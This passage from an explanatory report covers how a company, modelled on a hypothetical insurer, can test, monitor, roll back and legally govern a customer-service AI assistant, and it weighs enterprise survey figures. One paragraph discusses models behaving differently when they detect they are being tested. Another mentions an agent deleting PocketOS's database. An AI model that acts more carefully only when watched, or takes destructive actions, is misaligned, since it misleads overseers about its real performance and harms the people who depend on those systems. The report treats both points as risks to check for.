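A week at 1% would expose a few customers to a common fault instead of more than a thousand. The rarer fault has only about a 13% chance of occurring even once in that week, so the insurer has to keep monitoring after the full launch.

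Monitoring can use the same checks as testing. Each night, ordinary code can compare the day's refunds with the payment records. An LLM judge can grade a sample of replies, and the insurer can watch for sudden changes in how often the assistant refuses a refund or passes a customer to staff. A jump in refusals is worth investigating even if nobody has complained. Few companies seem to monitor this closely. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), based on the technology news site's June survey of 157 enterprises, reports that only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

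### When something goes wrong

An incident plan names the person who can switch off the assistant, or preferably just one part of it. If refunds go wrong, the insurer can disable the refund tool and leave the assistant answering questions. Staff then use the logs to find the affected customers, correct the payments, and add the case to the regression test. The insurer should rehearse this before launch to find gaps in the plan, such as having nobody available who can disable the refund tool.

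Many companies have no plan for AI failures. In a poll by BSI, the British standards body, 47% of businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). In a survey by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, only 42% could explain an AI failure to their leadership or a regulator, and 20% were unsure who would be responsible for one (TechRadar, *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could stop AI in a crisis*). In another survey, half of respondents were unsure how to build a "kill switch" (TechRadar, *These are the biggest risks businesses see around using AI*).

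IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of the organisations where this happened, 40% changed their AI policy or governance framework in response. The others may still have responded appropriately, since an incident such as a wrong refund may only require correcting one line of code. IBM sells tools for governing AI, so it benefits if executives think their policies need work.

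### Failures after a passed test

VentureBeat has repeatedly asked companies whether something that passed their internal tests had gone on to fail in front of customers. In June 2026, half said that this had happened in the past year, and a quarter said that it had happened more than once. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* puts the July figure at just under half. The August figure was 61%, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes…*

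The apparent rise may reflect a change in who was counted. The August figure covers only respondents whose organisations test before release, while VentureBeat describes the June and July figures as shares of all organisations surveyed. If 82% of the August respondents tested before release, then 61% of them would be 50% of the whole sample, the same as in June. The samples are also small, with 157 companies in June and 140 in August. Even if they had been drawn at random, 11 points would be about the largest gap that chance could easily produce.

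Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, an article on the June results, describes the findings as directional, not precise. Technical leaders whose chatbots have recently failed may be more eager than most to answer questions about reliability, which could make failures look more common than they are. But some respondents will not have heard about failures in other departments, which could make failures look less common.

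The 61% figure is the share of respondents who reported at least one failure, not the chance that a tested application will fail. Each respondent counts once, however many features the company has released. If each company released 20 features in a year, and each feature had a 4.6% chance of failing after it passed testing, 61% of companies would have at least one failure to report. With five releases a year, the chance per feature would have to be 17%, and with 100 it would be less than 1%. The survey doesn't contain enough information to tell which of these is closest to the truth.

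The severity of the failures is equally unclear, since a "customer-facing failure" might be a day-long outage or one wrong answer. With 20,000 conversations a day, the insurer would almost certainly have to answer "yes" even if its assistant were better than the staff it replaced. The survey is good evidence that systems can fail after passing tests, but much weaker evidence that the tests were bad.

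Respondents' trust in testing changed even more from month to month. The share who fully trusted automated tests was 5% in June and nearly three times that in July. According to VentureBeat, most of the increase came from companies that had not had a customer-facing failure. Yet companies where a system had passed a test and then failed with customers were the most likely to remove people from the release decision. Companies with many agents have more chances to see one fail and more reason to automate their releases, which could explain this pattern.

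### Withdrawn agents

For *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), Sinch, which sells messaging and calling systems, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. It found that 62% of organisations had AI agents communicating with customers. Of those, 74% had shut down or rolled back an agent because of a "governance failure". The most common reason was exposure of personal data (31%), followed by hallucination or risk to the brand (22%) and an inability to trace what had happened (16%).

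Sinch asked whether companies had ever withdrawn a deployed agent, so a company that switched off one of its ten agents for a weekend counts the same as one that abandoned them all. The question also did not separate agents that had passed a test from untested ones. Withdrawing an agent promptly may also be a sign of good management. Technical leaders were more likely than business leaders to report a withdrawal (77% versus 69%).

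The rate was higher, 81%, among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) suggests that better monitoring reveals failures that others miss. This is plausible, but these organisations may also run more agents, or may have built their safeguards because an earlier agent failed. Sinch would need to know how many agents each organisation ran and how often they failed per conversation to tell these explanations apart.

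Sinch's proposed remedy, better communications infrastructure, deserves more suspicion, partly because Sinch sells it. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also found that 75% of confident organisations had withdrawn an agent, almost the same as the overall rate. Confidence therefore does not seem to predict fewer withdrawals, and the infrastructure associated with it may not prevent them either.

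BSI's research on the cost of AI failure, repeated in its *Human by Design* (2026), found that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and 38% had a programme for governing AI. The first figure covers AI failures in general, so it doesn't measure how often tests miss problems. BSI also sells certification and training, and a high failure rate alongside a low governance rate would help it sell both.

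Companies also switch off AI that works. In Applause's 2026 survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation had deactivated live AI features in the past year because the features cost more than they were worth.

### Why tested systems fail

None of these surveys shows how often each cause leads to failure. Chance accounts for some failures, because a test of a few hundred cases will usually miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000. A bigger test would catch more of these rare faults, but many failures have causes that more test cases of the same kind would not reveal.

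Test inputs are often unlike real use. In VentureBeat's June survey, the weakness respondents named most often (29%) was that tests matched real outcomes poorly. One reason, according to Lu and colleagues, is that most benchmarks state exactly what the agent should produce, while a real request leaves out conditions that the person considers obvious, and the necessary information may be scattered across several documents. On their 94 tasks from real companies, scores ranged from 62 out of 100 in technology research to 30 in human resources, so good results in one department are a poor predictor of results in another.

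The way customers use a system can also change after it is tested. Suppose the insurer accidentally prints the wrong premium in 30,000 renewal letters. For the next week, most refund requests concern letters sent after the test was written. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* quotes Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who argues that some necessary adjustments become apparent only when customers use an agent, which is surely true in a case like this.

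Parts of a system that pass their own tests can still fail when a customer uses them together. Organisations in Sinch's survey ran their agents on an average of 3.3 channels, such as web chat, email and telephone, and 55% were building their own way of carrying a customer's history from one to another. Suppose the insurer has one assistant for chat and another for telephone calls, and both pass the refund test. A customer gets her €42 back in the chat at noon, but she is not sure that it worked, so she phones an hour later. The telephone assistant pays her again because its copy of the payment records updates only at night. Each assistant made the correct decision on the information it had, so a tester would have to follow one customer through both to find the fault.

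A system that passed its tests can still fail because something changed afterward. The supplier may replace the model without changing its name, but the company's own changes can cause just as much trouble. For example, an insurer's legal department might rewrite the cancellation clause without knowing that the assistant reads it, and the regression test would not run because no programmer changed the code. The insurer can prevent this by running the test automatically whenever someone edits a document, prompt, tool or permission. Someone still has to update the expected answers, or the test will mark correct answers about the new clause as errors.

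Some applications go live because of a deadline. In a survey of 3,700 business and technology decision-makers in 23 countries by the security company TrendAI, 67% said they had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns (Knowles, 2026, *TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment*). One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but said that the wish to keep up with competitors and internal demand had outweighed them.

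Under such pressure, the team can rerun a failed test and hope it passes, instead of openly lowering the pass mark. Suppose the insurer allows an error rate of up to 2% on 450 separate accounts, and the assistant's true rate is 3%. The assistant has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the team runs the test five times on fresh accounts and keeps the best result, the chance rises to about 50%. The insurer should therefore decide in advance how many runs count, and keep the failed ones on file.

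A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Test conversations often contain clues, such as an invented street, a customer who explains her problem in perfect order, or a payment system that answers instantly. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all conventional test conversations as tests. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it performs in use. But a model can detect a test and still behave as usual, and none of the surveys links a customer-facing failure to this cause. It probably explains few wrong refunds, which tend to have more ordinary causes. The insurer can check for this effect by replaying real conversations and comparing the error rate with that for invented conversations about the same types of request.

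### Whether people and monitoring can make up for it

A company can have a person approve what the application does in case tests miss something. Enterprises seem to be returning to this approach. Plumb reports that, among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. VentureBeat calls the increase statistically significant, but the July and August respondents were separate groups of volunteers, and the calculation cannot correct for that. In August, 32% already let some low-risk changes go live on automated results alone, and another 24% were working towards it.

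The insurer's staff can manage the workload if they have to approve only refunds. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a day, of which 20 are wrong. At one minute each, checking them takes about 17 hours, a little more than two people's working day. If the staff catch 80% of the errors, four wrong refunds a day get through instead of 20.

The 80% figure is doubtful because a member of staff who approves everything without looking is still right 98% of the time, so her record gives little sign of a problem. The insurer can measure her attention by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue and counting how many she stops. Whether she catches an error also depends on what the assistant shows her. If it has read a namesake's payments and presents them as evidence, the refund will look correct unless she opens the customer's file herself.

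Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. An engineer who had to confirm the deletion of PocketOS's database would have had a chance to stop it. Approving the wording of ordinary replies is impractical, because the insurer would need more than 80 people to read them all.

Monitoring suits the opposite case, where mistakes are frequent and the company can correct them. If a nightly check finds 20 wrong refunds, the insurer can correct them the next morning. Monitoring can also reveal a pattern that no approver would notice, such as smaller payments to customers with Turkish names. But it cannot undo the disclosure once the assistant has read out Lena Brandt's medical claim to Jonas. And if the insurer monitors conversations with the same LLM judge that it used for testing, it will probably miss the same failures that testing missed.

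Limits on what the application can reach are therefore still necessary, even with human approval and monitoring. VentureBeat's respondents expected their spending to grow most on human review (30%), followed by tools for observing live systems (26%) and automated tests (21%). None of the surveys compares customer-facing failures at companies where people approve the application's actions with those at companies where they don't, so any estimate of how much the extra review will achieve is largely a judgement.

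### Legal duties to test

No general law in the EU or the United States requires every company to test a generative AI application before releasing it. New York City requires bias audits for hiring tools, and the GDPR requires companies to test the security measures that protect personal data. Other testing duties depend mainly on what the application is for.

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a general rule, but its testing duty covers only *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance. The provider of such a system must test it before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. A company that only uses the system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and assign competent people to oversee it.

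A company that builds an application on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that application, not merely a user. The insurer is therefore a provider, but its assistant, which answers questions about car insurance and pays small refunds, is probably not high-risk. The insurer's main duty under the Act is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI.

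The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for that disclosure duty and most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older guides may give dates that no longer apply, so a company with a high-risk system should check the current official text.

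European insurers and banks have a separate duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. All but the smallest financial firms must test the computer systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. If the assistant is one of those systems, the insurer has to test its security and its ability to withstand disruption, but the act does not require it to check whether the refunds are correct.

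A company with no duty to test an application can still have to pay for the application's mistakes. Air Canada, for example, was liable for its chatbot's answer about bereavement fares under ordinary rules on careless statements, which don't depend on a duty to test.
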